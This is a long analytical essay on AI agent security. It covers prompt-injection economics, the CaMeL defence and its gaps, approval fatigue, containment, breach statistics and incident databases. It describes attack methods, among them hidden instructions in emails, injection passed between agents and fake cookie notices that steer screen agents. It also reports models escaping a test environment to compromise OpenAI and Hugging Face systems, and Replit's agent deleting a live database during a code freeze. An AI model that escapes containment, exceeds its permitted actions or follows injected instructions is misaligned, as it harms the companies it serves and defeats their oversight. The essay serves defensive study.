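Those who find the falling rates encouraging can argue that attackers have limited budgets. An attack is worth making when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance an attempt succeeds, *V* is the value of a success to the attacker, and *c* is the cost of an attempt. If *p* falls from 4.7% to 0.1%, the average number of attempts needed rises from about 21 to 1,000, and many attacks are no longer worth making.

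Detection strengthens this argument. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected (*d* = 5%), an attacker whose attempts succeed 4.7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding before being caught. If only 0.1% of attempts succeed, that chance falls to about 2%. A model that is hard, but not impossible, to fool could therefore protect a company quite well, as long as somebody is watching the logs.

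But the calculation assumes that the attacker has to practise on the victim. Anyone can buy access to the same assistant and try thousands of messages on their own account, where the victim can't see them. Shade trains on older Claude models and then succeeds against newer ones, so practice on one model does carry over to another. It is less clear how well it carries over to an unfamiliar company with different tools and data, because Shade was tested on the same scenarios it trained on. The published tests barely cover this question, which the two sides could usefully debate.

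The sceptics' main argument is that no fixed test can set a limit on what a determined attacker will find. Nasr and colleagues say that passing an evaluation means only that the evaluation failed to show the defence is broken. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), go further: "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries." They argue that each proposed fix gives attackers something new to imitate, such as the markers around trusted text or a claim to higher priority.

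The sceptics have the better case that resistance is not a security boundary. The stronger version of Shade broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios in every configuration Anthropic reports, with or without probes. The economic argument may still be right about ordinary criminals, who send the same message to many companies and move on. But it currently rests mostly on assumed costs, because neither Nasr and colleagues nor the system cards report what a successful attack cost to develop.

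An experiment could measure that cost. Skilled attackers with automated tools and full knowledge of the defences would practise on their own copy of a complete product, with its guardrails on, then get a few attempts at a deployment they had never seen. The organisers would repeat this with ten times the budget, then a hundred times, and publish the cost of the first success in each scenario. The economic reading would hold for anything worth less than the largest budget if most deployments survived that budget and kept doing so as attackers learned. It would fail if a day on rented computers were enough to break most of them.

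The closest existing thing is a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to attack its product. Anthropic used to report results from a live bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly, but in July it was still setting up the one for Opus 5. Publishing the hours worked and money paid alongside the success rate would make a bounty more informative than another fixed benchmark. The results still could not prove that a better-funded attacker would fail. Proving that would require a guarantee covering every possible input, like the one parameterised queries give a database.

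## Do access, containment and approval controls hold, and what do they cost?

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, in 2025 to give agents a guarantee of that kind. It limits what a fooled model can change but doesn't make the model harder to fool. In published tests, it has stopped almost every attack but has also kept agents from finishing many ordinary tasks.

### How CaMeL runs a request

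CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A privileged model reads the user's request, but never the emails or web pages involved, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined model reads the outside text, but it has no tools and can only return a piece of information, such as a name or a draft. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result under a label, so the privileged model can refer to a result without seeing it.

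Suppose the employee asks the email assistant to answer a supplier's latest question from recent messages. The program might look like this:

```
message  = read_latest_email(sender="supplier")
question = quarantined_model("What is the sender asking?", message)
results  = search_mail(question)
reply    = quarantined_model("Draft an answer", question, results)
send_email(to="supplier", body=reply)
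```

The privileged model sets all five steps before the assistant opens the supplier's email. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward mail to another address, the assistant does not follow it, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the email cannot add one.

The attacker can still influence the values the program handles. The hidden passage might make the quarantined model report that the supplier is asking about the planned acquisition. The program would then search for the acquisition and draft a reply containing what it found, without departing from the plan.

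CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The draft reply inherits the labels of the acquisition messages. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or blocks the call. If the policy lets text go only to people who may read its sources, the interpreter blocks the reply, because the supplier may not read the acquisition messages.

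The same policy would block a legitimate reply, because the messages about the supplier's invoice are internal too. The company would have to write an exception for invoice details or ask the employee to approve the reply. Like any reference monitor, CaMeL also does little to keep false information out of a summary.

### What it stops, and how many tasks it still completes

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL against adaptive attacks on 57 banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo. A separate model wrote the injections and revised them over six rounds, using only feedback on whether each one had worked.

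| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, no defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

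On average, agents completed 73% of the tasks without CaMeL and 37% with it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a similar result after adapting CaMeL to run on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but agents completed only 29 tasks with it, compared with 59 with SecureClaw.

Other papers describe CaMeL's task performance more favourably. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls it "comparable" to that of an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put it at 67% of AgentDojo tasks, although they cite the wrong work for the figure. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of model, since the privileged model has to write a correct program for data it will never see, and weaker models are bad at this.

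In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL reduced task completion less with stronger models. (One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL.) In their tests, a lead agent handed work to specialist agents, each with its own CaMeL. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had first written out exactly what each tool returns, so that the privileged model could plan for it.

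Most of the failures were the kind Xiang and colleagues describe, in which a fixed plan lacks a step that the agent turns out to need. In other cases, a specialist agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued anyway. These tests used no data policies, so all of the lost performance came from planning in advance. A company that also restricted where data could go might lose more.

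CaMeL's security benefit looks small for the best models. It cut the average success rate of attacks adapted from AgentDojo from 12.9% to 0.2%, but older models accounted for nearly all of the difference. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5. On these results alone, a buyer could reasonably doubt that the benefit justifies losing 13 points of usefulness. But the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general robustness. The stronger version of Shade showed how quickly a low rate can rise when the attacker improves. The main reason to use CaMeL is that its restriction on new steps also holds against attacks that no benchmark contains.

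### Where the guarantee runs out

The few attacks that still succeeded in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues all crossed from one agent to another. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data elsewhere. The lead agent puts the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore reads the planted instruction and adds an email to its program, which leaks the data even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules.

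The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. No attack then succeeded, but the completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A company that buys several agents can't assume the combination is safe, even if each agent is well protected.

The interpreter also has flaws, including one that Garby and colleagues found and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe. A program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email's author determined it. A policy that relies on the label can then allow something it should refuse.

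Agents that operate a screen are harder still to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, against 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also control which branch the agent followed. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan already included dismissing cookie notices. Policies help little here, since a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning.

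These drawbacks may explain why products have been slow to adopt the design. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, says that no mainstream harness had adopted it, and names Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI among those that had not. Claude Code has since kept to a different approach. Christodorescu and colleagues, citing its documentation from October 2026, say it combines permission rules, an optional sandbox and a model that assesses actions.

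### Why the rules are hard to write

CaMeL enforces whatever policy it is given, and how hard it is to write a good one depends largely on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by this measure. Some requests state everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file. A few leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request stated everything, 63.9% when it left out details, and 87.5% when it left the action open.

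In the to-do list example, the request contains almost no information on which to base a policy. Ma and colleagues found that two defences that derive permissions from the request, Progent and DRIFT, often allowed only reading in such cases, which blocks the attacker but also stops the agent from completing the list.

Progent also shows that a control can have little effect on task completion when tasks are predictable but reduce it sharply when they are more open-ended. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 52.4% to 7.7%, while task completion fell only from 66.7% to 63.2%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced completion from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE, a defence by some of the same researchers who built AutoDojo, did much better there. It checks whether the sensitive details of an action trace back to the user, and the agent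 completed 43.3% of the tasks while 2.9% of attacks succeeded. The heavy losses under CaMeL may therefore not be typical of every design that tracks where data came from, though an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

Tasks also change while an agent works on them. In their 2025 paper, Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent asked to summarise an entry in an issue tracker. It discovers that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Most users would be pleased, but text that the agent read has changed what it did, which is also how prompt injection works. The researchers distinguish the two cases by who wrote the text and how far the task changed. Enforcing a policy based on that distinction would mean judging both factors while the agent was running.

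A company can make a vague word like "sensitive" enforceable by replacing it with a list, such as everything in the acquisitions folder and every message copied to the legal department. Software can apply that list perfectly and still miss an email in which a director casually mentions the deal. It will also block harmless messages copied to the legal department, such as lunch invitations.

Labels tend to spread until they restrict too much, so designers usually allow exceptions. Declassification releases a particular piece of restricted information, such as the payment date of an invoice to the supplier named on it. Endorsement lets a program treat a particular piece of outside data as trusted. Attackers can target each exception. Digital signatures can show who sent a document, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that they cannot show whether it is safe to act on.

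Some rules apply to a whole task rather than a single action. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so an agent might spend an hour analysing a security alert, try to disconnect a computer from the network, and only then find that it needed approval. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the program before it runs and, if a required step is missing, prompts the privileged model to add it. The extension simplifies loops to check them, so it can reject safe programs.

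CaMeL also needs upkeep because every tool requires a policy function. Tallam and Miller expect that an organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Their prediction is plausible, but it comes from a company paper, not a deployment.

### Approval and fatigue

When the rules don't settle a request, the software can ask a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this suits an email assistant fairly well, because its user expects to send something and can read the draft on a desktop screen. It works less well through a voice interface. They also warn against exempting internal messages from approval, because an attacker might want the assistant to tell an employee to ignore a security alert.

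Coding agents ask for approval much more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the user saw a prompt, but it contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

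When people stop reading approval prompts, specialists call it approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a tool should not treat it as evidence that the user trusts the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

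The 290 reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often people accept prompts. Even an exact acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because if an agent's requests are almost always reasonable, careful and careless users will both accept almost all of them. A more useful test would plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them. Organisations could run this test on their own staff, as many already do with fake phishing emails.

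Product designers have tried several ways to make agents ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, and others that accept one permission for a whole session. Both save time, but a session-wide permission also covers whatever an attacker gets the agent to do later in the session. Approving everything inside a sandbox limits the possible damage if the sandbox is configured correctly.

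### When a model gives the approval

Vendors can also have a model decide which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way, and *Let the Agent Do It?* says Anthropic introduced it partly to reduce approval fatigue.

Having a model review agents' requests, and sending staff only the ones it stops, could easily be safer than asking a person to approve every request, because nobody would read thousands of them with care. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the model catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. Staff then have about 109 requests to read, 9 of them harmful, and one harmful request gets through.

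But the 90% is just another way of stating an attack success rate. It was measured on the harmful requests in some test, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model misses it. The company has replaced a rule, or at least a human decision, with a machine learning component, and has to scrutinise that component as closely as the main model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, that used deliberately ambiguous requests and no attacker. Automated permission systems still missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority.

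Christodorescu and colleagues object to making such a model the final authority, because nobody can state exactly what it will allow. Their objection seems right for actions that a company could not undo, but it is weaker when the model works inside fixed limits and the realistic alternative is approval by a tired employee. If the email assistant can write only to known suppliers, a mistake by the reviewing model can do less harm than if the assistant could write to anyone.

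McKerchar recommends automatic approval for safe, frequent actions and human approval for rare, irreversible ones, including any change to the agent's own tools or permissions. The agent could propose a new tool, but a person would have to review it before the agent could use it. He wants people to approve with a passkey or something similar, tied to the particular request, because the agent might be able to press an approval button itself. Human approval delays an action by seconds or minutes and a new tool by perhaps hours, and somebody has to be available to give it.

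### Can these controls contain a capable model?

All of these controls depend on the software around the model working. A capable enough model might bypass that software, with or without an attacker's help. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The organisational failures are at least as instructive as the technical ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another internal team had noticed related behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that training may have rewarded some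 of the behaviour. Remedies therefore have to cover security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and no single team is likely to have all that expertise.

Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the controls in the incident were incomplete, because they left open indirect routes that a properly built boundary would have closed. They conclude that the incident does not show containment to be hopeless. They add that explicit rules are easier to improve than a model's behaviour, because staff can check a rule against a specification and, if the enforcement works, tightening a rule never permits something it used to forbid.

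This is a fair answer to the claim that containment cannot work, but no escape could ever count against it, because somebody can always name a control that was missing. The advantage of tightening rules also depends on enforcing them correctly, and a capable model would attack that enforcement. A better test is to build the boundary first and then let strong models try to break it. For most organisations, the more important question is whether they could build perfect containment when OpenAI did not, rather than whether it is possible.

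The answer probably depends on how much the agent can access. Christodorescu and colleagues concede that containment is particularly difficult when it relies on large, general-purpose services, and they favour small components built for the purpose. A coding agent with a command line and an internet connection has far more places to look for a flaw than an email assistant that can call five tools and cannot run code. The objection is therefore much more serious for coding agents, and for models being deliberately tested on hacking, than for the email assistant.

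Several of McKerchar's suggestions limit what an agent holds or can reach, which leaves less to attack. A separate process can hold the password for a service and make the calls, so the agent chooses only the tool and a few details and has no password to leak. However, the agent can then use only the services that someone has set up for it. Restricting the agent to a short list of network destinations also blocks many leaks, but an agent meant for open-ended research can do little under that restriction. Sandboxes reduce an agent's usefulness less, but McKerchar reports that most harnesses leave them off by default, and they don't prevent misuse of the tools the agent legitimately has.

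A company still needs someone who can stop an agent. At OpenAI, monitoring produced an alert about three weeks before the most serious events, and the people who received it had to judge, without knowing what would follow, whether it justified halting the work. A company can make that judgement easier by deciding beforehand which alerts stop an agent automatically and who may restart it.

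## Where breaches of AI systems have begun

How much access controls would help depends on how attackers get in. The most widely quoted evidence is the annual Cost of a Data Breach study, which the research firm Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM (2026) sponsors and analyses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. They came from 17 industries and 16 countries and regions, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), and each breach exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records.

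More than 20% of these organisations reported a breach of their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the figure does not measure the risk to an average company. Wider use of AI and better detection may each explain part of the rise. In the previous edition, IBM (2025) reported that a further 8% did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI.

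The two most common causes in 2026 were in the systems around the model. Compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) accounted for 27% of the AI breaches, and cloud misconfigurations for another 27%. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the affected companies' environments rather than flaws in a particular model. It also reports similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors.

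This supports the infrastructure view, but less firmly than IBM suggests. Even if the two categories do not overlap, nearly half of the breaches had other causes. The categories also describe only how the attacker got in. A compromised plug-in can feed hidden instructions to a model, so the same breach could be both a plug-in failure and a prompt injection. The open and vendor groups each include both robust and weak models, so we cannot tell from comparing them whether a more robust model would have had fewer incidents. IBM also sells data security and access management products, which gives it a commercial interest in the infrastructure view.

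### Testing the 92% figure

Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92% lacked proper AI access controls. But only 40% of all organisations in the study reported using access controls on their AI models and data, so even if controls made no difference, about 60% of the breached organisations would have lacked them.

The gap between 60% and 92% is still large. Suppose exactly 20% of organisations had an AI breach. Out of every 1,000 organisations, 200 would have had a breach, 16 with proper controls and 184 without. If the 40% figure measures the same thing, 400 of the 1,000 had controls. The AI breach rate would then be 4% with controls (16 of 400) and 31% without them (184 of 600).

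But the two figures probably measure different things, because the first is about *proper* access controls and the second is about any access controls. A company with weak controls could count as lacking proper ones in the first figure and as having access controls in the second. The table shows how the result changes if fewer organisations had proper controls. Only the 40% in the first row comes from the study.

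| Organisations with proper controls | AI breach rate with them | AI breach rate without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 31% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 8% | 23% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 8% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

So the 92% figure is compatible with either a very strong association or none. Self-reporting makes it even harder to interpret, because a company that has just had a breach has good reason to decide that its controls were not proper, while one with identical controls and no breach may be satisfied with them.

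The numbers are also too small to treat the change from 97% to 92% as progress. In 2025, 97% of the roughly 78 organisations with an AI breach lacked AI access controls, so two or three had them. In the 2026 study, 92% of about 120 such organisations lacked proper controls, so roughly ten had them.

"Access control" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a limit on who may use an AI system or a limit on what the system may do. A login page on the email assistant keeps strangers from opening it, but it does nothing about a message that a stranger sends to an employee. A limit on where the assistant can send mail would help protect against such a message. A company with only the first kind of control could truthfully report having access controls.

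Even a strong association would not prove that missing controls caused the breaches. Companies that adopt AI quickly may have more AI systems to attack and less time to secure each one. Companies with poor security in general may lack AI access controls and also leave cloud storage open, and the attacker may have got in through the open storage. A better study would record each company's controls before any breach, then compare companies with similar numbers of AI systems and similar security elsewhere. The attacks described earlier give good reasons to think access controls help, but the 92% figure adds only modest support.

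### The costliest incidents were attacks on models

The same study has evidence for the machine learning side. Model inversion was the most expensive type of AI incident, at an average of $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives $5.33 million for incidents involving AI.

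An average cost doesn't show how often an attack happens. Five inversion attacks at $6.07 million each would cost about $30 million, while thirty misconfigurations at $5 million each would cost $150 million. With only about 120 affected organisations, the average for each type of attack may also rest on a handful of cases, and one expensive breach could change it a lot. The victims may also differ by type of attack. A company that trains models on confidential records is likely to be a bank or a hospital, where any breach is expensive.

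It is also surprising that companies could identify model inversion at all, because the attacker only has to query the model, and the queries may look like normal use. Some respondents may have used the term for any leak of data through an AI system. Where the attack was model inversion, part of the defence is to limit queries, which is another form of access control.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance says the hackers prepared for months, staged fake job interviews, altered a developer tool and compromised some of its AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). Muncaster (2026) attributes the theft to North Korea in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

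Commentators disagree about how much of this was an AI attack. Some headlines gave the AI tool as much prominence as the job interview. Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was an AI tool belonging to the victim, and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's point is fair, but a mostly familiar attack can still depend on its one new step. The theft depended on AI only if the hackers could not have reached the money without the internal tool. Otherwise, the tool just made the theft easier. The word "compromised" could mean that they operated the tool with stolen credentials, which is an access problem, or that they misled the model, which is a robustness problem. In either case, the tool could do only what its permissions allowed.

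Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance responded by rebuilding systems and withdrawing the affected engineers' credentials. Any company would do that after a break-in, so the response is weak evidence about the AI's role.

In a survey that allowed only one cause per incident, researchers could reasonably classify this theft as social engineering, software supply chain or AI. The averages may also leave out losses this large. The 2026 IBM study covers data breaches of moderate size and ended eight months before the theft.

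### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Security researchers were arguing about how much attackers use machine learning methods well before companies had agents. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found little sign of this. Many academic attacks find the most effective change to an input by using gradients, which measure how small changes would alter the model's output, but the attackers in the few recorded cases had mostly guessed.

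The researchers looked in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and could not find a single real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, as Apruzzese explained in a later talk. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which is where one would expect to find carefully computed evasions. The case study found no evidence of any. (The database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so the search would be worth repeating.)

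Their explanation was that attackers use whatever method is easiest, and that a model is only one component of a larger system, which usually has easier ways in. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common types already got past detection.

This finding applies less clearly to agents. Computing a gradient takes expertise and often access to the model, but anyone who can write an email can attempt a prompt injection. The same economics that once made attacks on models unlikely may now make some of them attractive. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) still says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise. It cites the same paper and a 2024 study for this claim, so it adds no new evidence about agents.

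### Incidents sorted by cause

Newer collections of incidents do cover agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The causes differed greatly between demonstrations and other incidents.

| | Demonstrations by researchers | Incidents with real-world harm |
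|---|---|---|
| Total | 89 | 72 |
| No attacker | 1 | 62 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |

Real harm most often occurred because an AI system acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, or because nobody had limited its authority or required confirmation before it acted. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

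Wang and colleagues also tested causes experimentally. They rebuilt incidents offline in two versions that differed only in whether they contained the hazard blamed for the harm. In the Replit case, the software tests used the live database in one version and a temporary one in the other. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 sessions without it. Across 108 replications, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. This is good evidence that the hazards can cause such harm, although it cannot prove what happened in the original incidents.

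Most of these cases fall outside AI security in the strict sense because nobody attacked the agent, but they still bear on where a company should put its effort. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, whether an attacker or a misunderstanding leads it to try. Training the model to ignore injected instructions would not have helped, because there were none.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. In 81 of them, a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm. Attacks account for 44 of those 81, failures without an attacker for 34, and security research for three. Attackers' share is therefore more than half, compared with a seventh in Wang and colleagues' collection. The two collections cover different periods and use different criteria for inclusion. For instance, Wang and colleagues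 put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Including those would raise the attackers' share of their cases only to about a quarter, so the choice of incidents and labels must also contribute to the difference.

The collections consistently show that published demonstrations are a poor guide to harm. Of 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations in the registry, five involved real harm. The registry also has 336 cases in which a generative agent acted. Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, is the largest source of these, with 75 cases, none of which harmed anyone.

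Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security products, warn against treating their counts as rates. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, and companies seldom report controls that worked. For 390 of the 487 events, the sources do not describe how any control performed, so readers cannot use the registry to check IBM's claim about access controls.

A third collection, of 6,639 labelled incidents, is much larger but further removed from actual breaches. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks the main risks for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the incidents with the votes of about 29 practitioners. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first among 20 risks, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data,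 with a plausible range of fourth to eighteenth.

Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend actively against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and reach the public record. The choice of sources may matter more, because about 95% of the incidents come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list known flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. These databases are better suited to recording a bug in a particular version of a product than a weakness that nearly every language model shares, so prompt injection could be common and still have few entries.

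### Why manipulation may go unrecorded

Investigators can find a misconfigured cloud account weeks later because the setting is still there, but manipulation of a model can leave much less evidence. In the email example, the log looks normal, and the hidden passage was only one part of a text that the software assembled for a single request. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that such text may exist only briefly, and recommend storing all of it in a form that nobody can alter. Doing so is expensive and means keeping copies of private data.

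*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in which a user of GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, received a report containing false information. The model might have made it up, or somebody might have altered a web page or planted a false document in the agent's knowledge base. The log was detailed enough to trace the problem to the knowledge base, but not to the step that had let the bad content in. An analyst would have needed hours to inspect the 1,518 candidate places in the program's code by hand. The researchers built a tool that found the right place in all eight of their test incidents, but it covers only agents that follow a fixed workflow. A company with no such tool and no obvious loss might reasonably blame the model and investigate no further.

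Logs may also expire too early. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow compromise could take longer to discover. Organisations in the 2026 IBM study took an average of 247 days, or about eight months, to identify and contain a breach, according to Security Management. Amendments to the Act have postponed the high-risk requirements until at least December 2027.

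The law will not fill the gap in the public record either. The Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems and depends on harm, so a company whose agent followed an attacker's instructions without causing serious harm would not have to report it.

Breach statistics could be considerably distorted if investigators identify some causes more reliably than others. Suppose misconfiguration and manipulation each caused 100 breaches, and investigators correctly identified 90 of the misconfigurations and 30 of the manipulations. Misconfiguration would then account for three-quarters of the explained breaches, although the two causes were equally common.

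Companies notice when billions of dollars disappear, and they investigate. Researchers and security vendors also have good reason to publicise any serious prompt injection attack they find. If manipulated models were behind many of the largest losses, more than two cases would probably have turned up among the 72 harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. Small leaks and subtly false answers are much easier to miss, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

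## Who owns the controls inside organisations

Access controls work only if somebody sets them and keeps them up to date, and survey results differ on who does this for AI. The results of two surveys from the summer of 2025 are especially far apart. In one, 53% of respondents said the security team leads the protection of AI. In the other, only 14.5% gave the security team or its head primary responsibility for AI security.

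### What each survey asked, and whom

The 53% figure comes from a survey of 300 IT and security professionals. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) discloses that Google paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Hillary Baron, a vice-president of research at the alliance, says in Techstrong TV's *AI Security* that most respondents came from the alliance's audience. Managers and staff were the largest group, at about a third of respondents.

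The 14.5% figure comes from a survey by Acuvity, which sells an AI security platform. The respondents were about 275 senior people at US companies with more than 500 employees, including chief information officers (CIOs), who run IT, and chief information security officers (CISOs). The results now appear in *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) under the name of Proofpoint, a larger security company.

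Four later surveys asked related questions. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in audit, governance, security and privacy. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports what 514 CISOs told IANS, a security research and advisory firm, and Artico Search, an executive recruiter. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covers a January 2026 survey in which the Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals about agents' access to company systems.

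| Survey | Subject of the question | Share naming the CISO or security team | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance and Google | Who leads on protecting AI | 53% | Not published in the summary |
| Proofpoint, from Acuvity's data | Who has "primary responsibility for AI security" | 14.5% | CIO or IT 29%, chief data officer 17.4%, infrastructure team 15%, technology chief or engineering 12.3%, shared 10.1% |
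| Cloud Security Alliance, reported by Help Net Security | Who is responsible when an agent does something unintended | 28%, including IT | Development or engineering 25%, business or product owners 18%, unsure 15% |
| ISACA | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm or serious error | 13% | Board or executives 28%, CIO or technology chief 18%, don't know 20% |
| Zeltser and Yu | Who is primarily accountable for AI security decisions | Fewer than half | Shared with no primary owner, one in eight; not yet established, one in eight |
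| IANS and Artico Search, reported by Hinton | Which executive has primary accountability for AI governance | 7% to 26%, depending on company size | No single executive, 15% to 19% |

In Acuvity's survey of 275 people, the CISO came fourth, behind the infrastructure team, but the gap between them was only one or two respondents, so the ranking is less precise than it looks.

### Why the answers conflict

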